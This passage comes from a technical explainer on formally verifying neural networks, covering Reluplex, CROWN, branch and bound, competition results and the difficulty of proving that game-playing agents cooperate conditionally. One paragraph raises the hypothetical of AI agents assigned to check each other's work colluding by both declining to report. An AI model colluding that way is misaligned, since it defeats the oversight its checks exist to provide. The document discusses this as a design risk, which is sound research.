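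The network is unexploitable, however, because it cooperates only when d₁ − d₂ ≥ 0.1, which implies d₁ ≥ d₂. This proof covers the entire square without examining any particular point. The margin of 0.1 also means that if each of the two numbers were wrong by up to 0.05, the true difference would still be at least 0 whenever the network cooperates. The drawback is that the network defects against the cooperators in the strip.

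With exact numbers and no margin, the network would satisfy the two-way property, but only because the example leaves out both real difficulties. First, the counterparts' behaviour has a known formula, d₁ ≥ d₂. (Even this formula compares two inputs, so it falls outside the constant limits that Flinkow and colleagues allow, although Cordeiro and colleagues describe linear conditions as the usual case for verifiers.) Second, no counterpart responds to the network. If we put Contrarian at (0.9, 0.1), no margin would help.

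### How the network reads its counterpart

DUPOC receives its counterpart's program text, but a network takes numbers as input, so someone has to choose an encoding e that turns each program q into a list of numbers e(q). Strictly, the conclusion of the property is N(e(q)) = C. The encoding determines how large the verification problem is and whether the property can hold.

| What the network reads | Size and type | Does it determine the counterpart's move? |
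|---|---|---|
| Weights | One number per weight, up to billions | Yes, together with the code that runs them |
| Source code | About 100 choices per character | Yes, but working it out may take arbitrarily long |
| A description in words | A string of discrete words | No |
| Past conduct | One entry per observed game | Only for situations like those observed |
| A similarity score | One number | Usually not |

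If a cooperator and a defector have the same encoding, N must make the same move against both, so it either cooperates and is exploited by the defector or defects and is unfair to the cooperator. This can happen even without a contrarian, and the last three rows of the table all run this risk. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other program observes, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomization are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, if A's network receives only a record of how B's agent behaved on a set of test inputs, B can submit an agent that behaves differently on all other inputs. Proof search does not solve the problem either. Duclaux and colleagues consider a version of DUPOC that receives a probability distribution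 over possible counterparts instead of the actual program. It can be exploited because the actual counterpart may not be among the programs whose cooperation it proved.

Complete encodings avoid this problem, but their size can prevent two networks from reading each other in full. Suppose both agents are networks like the digit classifier, in which each input has at least one weight of its own. To read all of B's weights and biases, A needs at least one weight for each of them. A also has at least one bias, so it must have more parameters than B. By the same reasoning, B must have more parameters than A, which is impossible. This limit doesn't apply to networks that read their input piece by piece and reuse the same weights, as language models do. It also doesn't apply to a network reading a ten-line program, which is long enough to implement Contrarian.

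A layer of 100 neurons can be written in 100! different orders, about 10¹⁵⁸, without changing what the network computes. When reading weights, N would also have to treat all these versions alike.

Source code is discrete, so methods designed for images fit it badly. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters if each character has 100 possibilities. Cordeiro and colleagues call the general difficulty the embedding gap, and illustrate it with an input that is either "Yes", encoded as 0, or "No", encoded as 1. A specification can list the two permitted values, but every such choice makes verification take much more computation. The common alternative is to allow every number from 0 to 1, including meaningless values like 0.97. This does little harm for robustness, because a proof that covers meaningless inputs also covers the meaningful ones, although a counterexample may be meaningless.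 It is a bigger problem for conditional cooperation, because the condition is that q cooperates, and a blend of two program texts is not a program that could cooperate or defect.

Closeness has little meaning for programs either. Flinkow and colleagues note that the region around an encoded sentence may contain no other valid sentence. Changing one character of a program can turn "return C" into "return D", so a good agent must be able to respond differently to two nearly identical inputs. Requiring local robustness to such changes would make the agent worse.

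Image verification can leave out unrealistic inputs, but a specification for a game has to cover them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that nobody has a precise definition of the images a network will be given in use, so specifications usually cover small regions around the training examples. They add that a network need not behave in any particular way on inputs that never occur in normal operation. In a game, the other player chooses the input and can earn 5 by finding one the developer considered unrealistic. So to guarantee that a network can't be exploited, "every program" has to mean every program the rules allow.

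### What counts as cooperating

So far C has been one of two symbols. It is hardly more than that in the system of Duclaux and colleagues, because their programs never refer to payoffs. The payoff table determines which move counts as cooperation and which as defection. Most situations have no such table, and a verifier cannot supply one.

Even a simple bargaining game has this problem. Two agents divide 10 units by each naming a claim, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 10. A's developer thinks a fair division gives A 6, perhaps because A did more of the work, and B's developer thinks each should get 5. Each developer proves that their network never claims more than what they consider its fair share. The networks claim 6 and 5, so both get nothing, although each provably does what its developer calls cooperating. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does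 not resolve such conflicts. They note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, and that even the goal is harder to state with three players, who may form coalitions.

It can be just as unclear who is cooperating. Barasz and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it doesn't, so on a suitable payoff table it is a CooperateBot. Nobody concludes that the person should cooperate in return by infecting friends. A specification that requires cooperation with every cooperator therefore needs a rule that excludes the virus, and someone has to write that rule before anyone can prove that a system meets the specification.

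Developers can avoid part of the problem by specifying what an agent must not do. For example, the aircraft specification rules out the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously close but, as Flinkow and colleagues point out, leaves four turns to choose from. This specification is precise and suits existing verifiers. But if two aircraft approach head-on, and one turns to its left while the other turns to its right, both move to the same side. They may then collide even though each network gave permitted advice. Whether they cooperate depends on both outputs, so a condition on either network's output alone cannot specify cooperation.

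Cooperation between two agents may also harm everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Each is tempted to report the other, and mutual cooperation means that neither does. In that setting, a proof of conditional cooperation would guarantee collusion. Levine defines a cooperative AI by whether its interactions lead to broadly good outcomes for humanity, and treats this as a property of a whole society of humans and AIs. That definition excludes collusion, but it is much further than "never advise clear of conflict" from being a formula about one network's outputs.

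## How verifiers prove a property of a network

Verifiers accept specifications of a limited form, usually a lower and an upper limit for each input and a linear condition on the outputs. Local robustness has this form, and so does the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. The algorithms that prove such statements differ mainly in how they handle ReLUs, and a network with two of them is enough to show the differences. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

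output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first ReLU changes nothing, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The effect of the second depends on which input is larger. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Otherwise it is x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the claims that the output never exceeds 2.5 and that it never exceeds 2.2 are both true. Some algorithms prove both claims, some only the first, and some neither.

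A ReLU is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it returns 0. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear problems are easy to solve. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so checking them one by one is practical only for very small networks.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm that either solves a set of linear equations and inequalities or shows that they have no solution. Reluplex takes a network and a description of a counterexample to the property. The property is false if Reluplex finds values that fit the description, and proved if it shows that no such values exist.

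The simplex method cannot handle the equation b = ReLU(a), which is not linear. Reluplex therefore gives each ReLU two variables, a for the value that goes in and b for the value that comes out, and lets them disagree for a while. To prove that the example's output never exceeds 2.2, it looks for values with:

- x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1
- a = x₁ − x₂
- x₁ + x₂ + b ≥ 2.2
- b = ReLU(a), which may fail at first

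Only the second ReLU appears here, because the limits on the inputs already show that the first is always active.

One possible run starts with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and b = 0.2. The output is then 2.2, but a is 0, so b should be 0 too. Reluplex can repair this by raising a to 0.2, which lowers x₂ to 0.8. Now x₁ + x₂ is 1.8, so b has to rise to 0.4 to keep the output at 2.2, and it is again 0.2 too high. Every further repair of this kind leaves the same gap. After five repairs to one ReLU, Reluplex stops repairing it and splits the problem into two cases. If the ReLU is active, the output is 2x₁, so x₁ would have to be at least 1.1 for the output to reach 2.2. If it is inactive, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. The simplex method finds that neither case has a solution, which proves the claim.

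Reluplex is a complete verifier because it can split on every ReLU if it has to, and in exact arithmetic it is also sound. It improves on trying all combinations by splitting only on ReLUs it fails to repair. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the limits on the variables enough to determine the states of all the others.

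Reluplex needed far fewer splits in practice than in the worst case, but its proofs still took a long time. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks using 1.5 million splits in total, about 37,000 per network. The longest chain of nested splits averaged 47, and a full tree of that depth would have 1.4 × 10¹⁴ branches. The 41 proofs took 110 hours in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

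### Why no verifier is known to be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give us a fast method for solving thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

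The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not C" as 1 − C. For a clause with the three terms p, q and r, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

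which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum over all m clauses. It can reach m only if some choice makes every clause true, so a verifier that decides whether the output can reach m also solves the formula.

A network's inputs, however, can take values between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, each term is 0.5, each sum is 1.5, and every clause counts as true in any formula, so the construction has to force each input to be near 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a component for this, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it permits every value from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance between x and ½, and requires it to equal ½. Only x = 0 and x = 1 meet this condition, so the proof then works.

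Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had noted that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but they had not shown that some counterexample always has a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU, which leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. Verification is therefore easy for any fixed number of ReLUs, but it is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer if that layer can be any width.

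Every false property has a short counterexample, but no known kind of proof is short for every true property. DUPOC accepts only proofs within its limit k, so a true property may have no proof that it accepts.

The difficulty of verification depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of ReLUs. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, the input space divides into at most roughly nʰᵈ regions on which the network is linear, and a verifier can check them one at a time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 units and 5 inputs, the formula gives about 10⁵¹ regions. One more input would multiply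 this by more than 10¹⁰. Whether a network reads its counterpart as five numbers or as a thousand characters of code therefore greatly affects what anyone can hope to prove about the network.

Exact verification of ReLU networks can stay hard after small random changes to the weights, so its difficulty does not depend on weights with exactly the right values. The simplex method, by contrast, can take exponential time on contrived problems but becomes fast after small random changes to their numbers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves the result for verification by turning a formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that must be false. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with u = 0 from formulas with u of at least m/10, and the difference between the largest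 outputs in these two cases grows in proportion to m. Noise of about 0.0005 on every weight almost never closes a gap that large. Unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems quickly, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over this noise for every starting network.

As Soltanalian notes, the hardness results don't imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. In a game, somebody might submit a hard network on purpose, but that would only prevent others from proving that it cooperates, and an agent like DUPOC defects without a proof. A developer who wants cooperation therefore has good reason to train a network that is easy to verify, and the hardness results don't rule that out. They do make it unlikely that any verifier will be fast on every network that strangers might submit.

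### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex's repairs as the default procedure. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLUs are from behaving correctly and uses a partly random search to try to bring the total down to 0. If the total reaches 0, it has found a counterexample. In the worked example with the limit of 2.2, the total can't go below 0.2, which is the gap that Reluplex's repairs failed to close. But getting stuck at 0.2 doesn't prove that 0.2 is the minimum, so Marabou splits on the ReLU that affects the total most and continues with the two cases.

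Several other changes made Marabou 2.0 faster. It represents each split as a new limit on an existing variable, whereas earlier versions added equations. This change more than halved the running time of its simplex engine. Marabou 2.0 can divide a problem among several processors. By default, it divides the input ranges when there are at most ten inputs and splits on ReLUs when there are more. It also recomputes bounds on the whole network at each new case, using the CROWN method described below.

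One application is close to game theory. Decima is a neural network that schedules jobs on a shared computer cluster, and a user might misreport what a job needs to get it scheduled earlier. Marabou proved that such a lie would not work for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, and it found exceptions among the rest. Each proof covers one profile, so the result is more like a set of local robustness proofs than a proof that lying never helps.

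### Interval bounds

Bound propagation doesn't search for a counterexample. It computes limits that the network's values cannot exceed, one layer after another, and checks whether the limits on the output are tight enough to prove the property. The simplest version uses intervals. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, take the lower limit of each value with a positive weight and the upper limit of each value with a negative weight. The upper limit works the other way round. With l and u for the limits on the values going into a layer, W⁺ for its positive weights, W⁻ for its negative weights and b for its biases, the new limits are:

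- lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b

In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove either claim, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because each ReLU's range is computed separately, even though both depend on the same x₂. An output of 3 would require x₂ to be 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second.

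Zonotopes keep track of such connections. A zonotope represents each value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, so terms from different neurons can cancel. Athavale and colleagues obtain 1.5 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃ for the output, where e₁ and e₂ come from the inputs and e₃ covers the error from treating the second ReLU as linear. This again gives a range of 0 to 3, but their error term is twice as large as it needs to be. The smallest sound error term gives a range of 0 to 2.5.

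### CROWN

CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Let z be the ReLU's input, with lower limit l and upper limit u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and equals z. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and equals 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and CROWN treats it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and CROWN uses the bounds

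αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line connects the ReLU's values at the two ends of its range. The lower line goes through the origin with slope α.

CROWN starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines, then writes the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line wherever a ReLU has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line is ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1), and

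output ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5.

A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, here x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals 2.5. So CROWN proves that the output never exceeds 2.5, but can't determine whether 2.2 is also an upper bound. Its bound is tighter than the one from intervals because x₂'s contributions from the two ReLUs partly cancel, leaving a single x₂ term in the final formula.

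Zhang and colleagues could compute such a bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core, whereas Reluplex could take hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN also covers functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid, given one line that bounds the function from above and another that bounds it from below. But CROWN is incomplete, and it could not prove the claim about 2.2 however long it ran.

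### Optimised slopes

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some give a tighter one, and the best choice depends on the property. Suppose we want to prove that the example's output is never less than 2x₁. With the lower line for the second ReLU,

output − 2x₁ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) − 2x₁ = (1 − α)(x₂ − x₁).

The right side is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals α − 1. This bound is 0 when α = 1, which proves the claim, but −1 when α = 0, which is too low to prove it. Proving that the output is never less than x₂ requires α = 0 instead.

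A large network has thousands of these slopes, too many to choose by hand. Alpha-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. It calculates how the bound would change with each slope, then moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound. The verifier can stop at any point, because each set of slopes along the way gives a sound bound.

Optimising the slopes doesn't help with the limit of 2.2, because the upper bound on the example's output uses only the upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

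### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the general procedure, which in outline is:

```
unresolved = [the whole problem]
while unresolved is not empty:
    take a case out of unresolved
    if a quick search finds a counterexample:
        stop and return it
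    compute a bound for the case
    if the bound does not prove the property:
        split the case in two
        add both halves to unresolved
return "proved"
```

A verifier can split the range of an input, or it can split the inputs by whether a chosen ReLU is active. De Palma and colleagues note that splitting on ReLUs works better when a network has many inputs. In the example, CROWN's bound of 2.5 does not prove the limit of 2.2, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The output is 2x₁ in one case and x₁ + x₂ in the other. Both are at most 2, so one split proves the claim.

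| Method | Upper bound on the output | "Never exceeds 2.5" | "Never exceeds 2.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 | unknown | unknown |
| CROWN | 2.5 | proved | unknown |
| CROWN with one split | 2 | proved | proved |

Here the verifier could bound each case over the whole square without using the condition that defines the case, but usually it needs the condition. Suppose that, in the case x₁ ≥ x₂, it has to show that the output is at least x₂. The output minus x₂ is 2x₁ − x₂, whose minimum over the whole square is −1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. That point is outside the case. Linear programming solvers can use the condition x₁ ≥ x₂, but they are slow and don't run well on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many similar calculations at once. CROWN runs well on GPUs but can't use the condition.

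Beta-CROWN, due to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, adds the condition to the formula with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the quantity β(x₁ − x₂) is never negative, so subtracting it from 2x₁ − x₂ can only make the result smaller. Any lower bound on the result is therefore also a lower bound on 2x₁ − x₂. With β = 1,

2x₁ − x₂ − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ ≥ 0,

which completes the proof. As with the slopes, every allowed β is sound, and gradient ascent looks for the best values of α and β together.

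On a common set of image classification problems, this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than with linear programming. Much of the gain comes from handling many cases at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the library behind these methods can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in a single GPU pass. The combined verifier is called alpha-beta-CROWN.

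Once the verifier has split on every unstable ReLU, each remaining case is linear, so the procedure always ends with an answer given enough time. In practice users set a time limit, and De Palma and colleagues point out that this makes complete verifiers incomplete on large networks. An agent that relies on any complete verifier therefore has to be able to handle a result of "unknown".

### Cuts and clipping

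Newer additions to alpha-beta-CROWN are designed to avoid splits. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that holds for the real network but does not follow from the straight-line bounds. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. With this inequality, the verifier can bound the output by (x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 1 + x₁, which is at most 2, so it needs no split.

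GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to use cuts, and BICCOS finds them during branch and bound. If the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that make one ReLU active and another inactive, no counterexample can have that combination of states. A cut that excludes the combination can tighten the bounds in the remaining cases. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues listed both methods as components of alpha-beta-CROWN, along with GenBaB, which extends splitting to functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, the verifier can also pass the problem to a general-purpose optimisation solver.

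Clip-and-Verify, a method from 2025, discards parts of the input set using bounds that the verifier has already computed. CROWN showed that the example's output is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5. This bound exceeds 2.2 only where x₁ > 0.8 and x₂ > 0.4, so any counterexample must lie in that corner of the square. There x₁ − x₂ ranges only from −0.2 to 0.6, so the upper line fits the ReLU more closely. A second run of CROWN on the corner gives a bound of 2.15 and proves the claim, again without a split.

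### Where the cost comes from

In the worst case, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases, so 20 unstable ReLUs can lead to about a million cases and 30 to about a billion. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check, because a case needs no further splits once its bound proves the property.

Bounds get looser with depth. In a network of 20 layers that each compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ without ReLUs, every two consecutive layers double both inputs, so the true ranges end up 2¹⁰ times as wide as at the start. Interval bounds double in width at every layer and end up 2²⁰ times as wide, which is about a thousand times too wide. CROWN avoids this error, but it adds a new one at each unstable ReLU. That error widens the computed ranges in the next layer, which can make further ReLUs unstable.

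Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds to save memory, and measured how the effect varied with depth in digit classifiers with ε = 0.02. With four layers of 256 units, the limits on the outputs moved by up to 6. With six layers they moved by almost 800, which makes them useless for comparing the ten digit scores.

A wider input set also loosens the bounds. The table shows CROWN's upper bound for the example on squares of growing size. The first three squares are centred at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and each input may differ from the centre by up to the given radius.

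| Input set | Range of x₁ − x₂ | Second ReLU | True maximum | CROWN's bound | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | stable | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Radius 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | unstable | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Radius 0.4 | −0.6 to 1 | unstable | 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole square | −1 to 1 | unstable | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Widening the input set therefore makes verification harder in two ways. First, some stable ReLUs become unstable, which gives the verifier more ReLUs to split on. Second, the lines fit each unstable ReLU less closely, so the verifier needs more splits before its bounds are tight enough. The two effects multiply because there are more possible cases and the verifier can settle a smaller share of them early.

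The first effect is greatest when a proof covers the whole input space. If a ReLU is inactive for every possible input, we could delete it, and if it is active for every possible input, we could replace it with a weighted sum. The first ReLU in the example is of this kind. So every ReLU that we can't delete or replace this way is unstable in a proof about all inputs, but many of them may be stable in a proof about one image and the inputs close to it.

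The ACAS Xu results of Katz and colleagues are consistent with this. Reluplex needed about 1,200 splits per network for a property where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It needed 37,000 for the property about distant, slow aircraft, where the other aircraft's position angle and heading are unrestricted. The comparison is only suggestive, because these properties differ in more than the size of their input sets. Reluplex ran out of time on another property, that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, and Katz and colleagues attribute this to the large input domain and the particular network.

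A verifier can also cover a large input set with small boxes and prove the property on each. If every input ranges from 0 to 1 and a box may be 0.04 wide, as in the digit example, each input's range divides into 25 intervals. Five inputs then need about 10 million boxes, which is feasible if each takes a fraction of a second. The 784 pixels of a digit need about 10¹⁰⁹⁶. The method could work for an agent that reads its counterpart as five numbers, but not for one that reads its counterpart's source code.

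## What the verifiers have certified so far

The best evidence of what these algorithms achieve in practice comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that researchers in the field have run since 2020. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The regular track, which is the main part of the contest, had 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), more than any other tool, but this doesn't mean that it verified 94% of the networks.

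### What the competition counts

Each problem, or instance, consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. A specification might require a network to keep its answer under all small changes to one photograph. The same requirement for another photograph is a separate instance. The 3,373 instances involve only 467 networks, and 200 of the instances use the same image classifier.

An instance also counts as settled if the verifier shows that the property is false. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 instances (59%) and found counterexamples in 1,182 (35%). It gave no correct answer for the other 209.

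These percentages depend heavily on which problems people submit. The competition groups related instances into benchmarks, and one benchmark of small sentence classifiers supplies 1,080 of the instances and 662 of the counterexamples. Without it, the share of proofs rises to 68% and the share of counterexamples falls to 23%. The official score avoids this problem by giving all 24 benchmarks equal weight, with 100 points for the best tool on each. Alpha-beta-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, and Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI coding tool, came second with 2,279.

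Each tool ran on one rented cloud machine, and most teams chose a type with a single GPU. The rules cap a benchmark's total time limit at six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded the cap. A tool therefore had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance and an average of 20 minutes for each instance about the largest image classifier. A tool may have left an instance unsettled only because it ran out of time. But the teams chose their tools' settings, so a developer without their expertise might get worse results on a new network.

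One entry, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries CROWN with and without optimised slopes, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as alpha-beta-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. SuperSimple produced results on fewer benchmarks, which explains part of both gaps. Even so, a simple search was usually enough to refute a false property, while most proofs needed more powerful methods. In a game, this favours a player looking for an exploit over a developer trying to prove that none exists.

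### Large networks, small input sets

The table shows nine of the 24 benchmarks, ordered roughly from the widest input sets to the narrowest. The last two columns give alpha-beta-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark | Input set | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proofs | Counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | The whole input square | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
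| Drone controller | Ring-shaped regions around a resting state | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Types of encounter | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | Ranges of queries or measurements | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Power grid | Loads near a known load | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| MetaRoom | Tiny camera movements | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
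| CIFAR-100 | Small changes to one image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | Small changes to one image | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG-16 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

No benchmark in the table combines a large trained network, thousands of inputs and a wide input set. The lattice networks come closest, since some have 67 million parameters and the proofs cover every permitted input. But they have only two inputs, they were randomly generated rather than trained, and many of their weights are zero.

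The two CIFAR-100 networks sort small colour photographs into 100 classes, and the TinyImageNet network sorts somewhat larger ones into 200. All three have about 20 layers, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved local robustness for 266 of the 400 images in the two benchmarks, found counterexamples for 71 and ran out of time on 63. These figures can't be used to estimate how often the networks are robust, because the benchmarks' designers left out every image that plain CROWN could already prove robust. The results show that branch and bound can settle many cases that bound propagation alone can't, even in networks with millions of parameters.

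VGG-16 is an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Some of them let only one pixel change, so at most three of the 150,528 inputs vary, one for each colour. Tracing the effects through the whole network is still an achievement, but fewer inputs vary than in an ACAS Xu encounter. Other properties let every pixel vary, but only near its value in a single photograph.

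MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, shows how small a realistic change may have to be. The network must still recognise an object when the camera turns slightly or moves by a distance on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and found six counterexamples.

We can compare input sets by the share of all possible inputs that they cover. If a colour image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and each may change by up to 2/255, then each value can vary over at most 4/255 of its full range. The set of permitted images therefore covers at most (4/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³, of all possible inputs. Proofs for 10,000 such images would cover at most about 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹. By contrast, one ACAS Xu property covers about one five-thousandth of the input range, and another covers all of it.

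For perception, this comparison makes the verifiers look worse than they are, because almost all possible inputs resemble static that no camera will ever record. The comparison is more relevant to a game, where the other player chooses the input.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu has the benchmark's most natural specifications because its inputs have a plain meaning. They are the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB and could replace a lookup table of over 2 GB. Earlier work to certify the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues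 consider these insufficient to certify the networks.

Three of the ten properties show how much the input sets differ:

| Property | Encounters it covers | Share of the input range |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Intruder over 55,947 feet away and much slower | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 3: "clear of conflict" is never the best advice | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching | About 1 in 40 million |
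| 7: a strong turn is never the best advice | All encounters with a large vertical separation | All of it, for one network |

In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN and two other tools settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds. Reluplex had needed 110 hours for 41 of them.

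Most of the counterexamples don't reveal dangerous advice. The order of the instances shows that 39 counterexamples concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the intruder is far away and slow. Katz and colleagues had already found this property false for 35 networks, and report that the violations were later judged acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is distant. Six more counterexamples come from applying properties 3 and 4 to three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded. Those networks handle encounters in which the aircraft won't lose vertical separation for at least a minute, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. In these cases the verifier worked correctly, but the specification required something the designers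 didn't need.

The remaining two counterexamples concern properties 7 and 8. Reluplex had run out of time on property 7, the one that covers its network's entire input range. Alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, so this network sometimes advises a strong turn when none should be necessary. A modern verifier can therefore give a useful answer about a whole input range, at least when there are five inputs and a counterexample is easy to find. The result doesn't show how long a proof would have taken if the property had been true.

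Proving all ten ACAS Xu properties wouldn't establish that the aircraft never collide. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the linear properties Reluplex can handle are only some of the possible functional properties. Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice, whereas a collision depends on how both aircraft move over time.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

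Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the training images. Certified training also uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the error anywhere in the box of slightly altered images around each training image, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare several versions of this method. All of them use interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest and loosest kind, which surprisingly gives the best results in training. One version, MTL-IBP, minimises

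w × (upper limit on the error in the box) + (1 − w) × (error on the worst image an attack finds),

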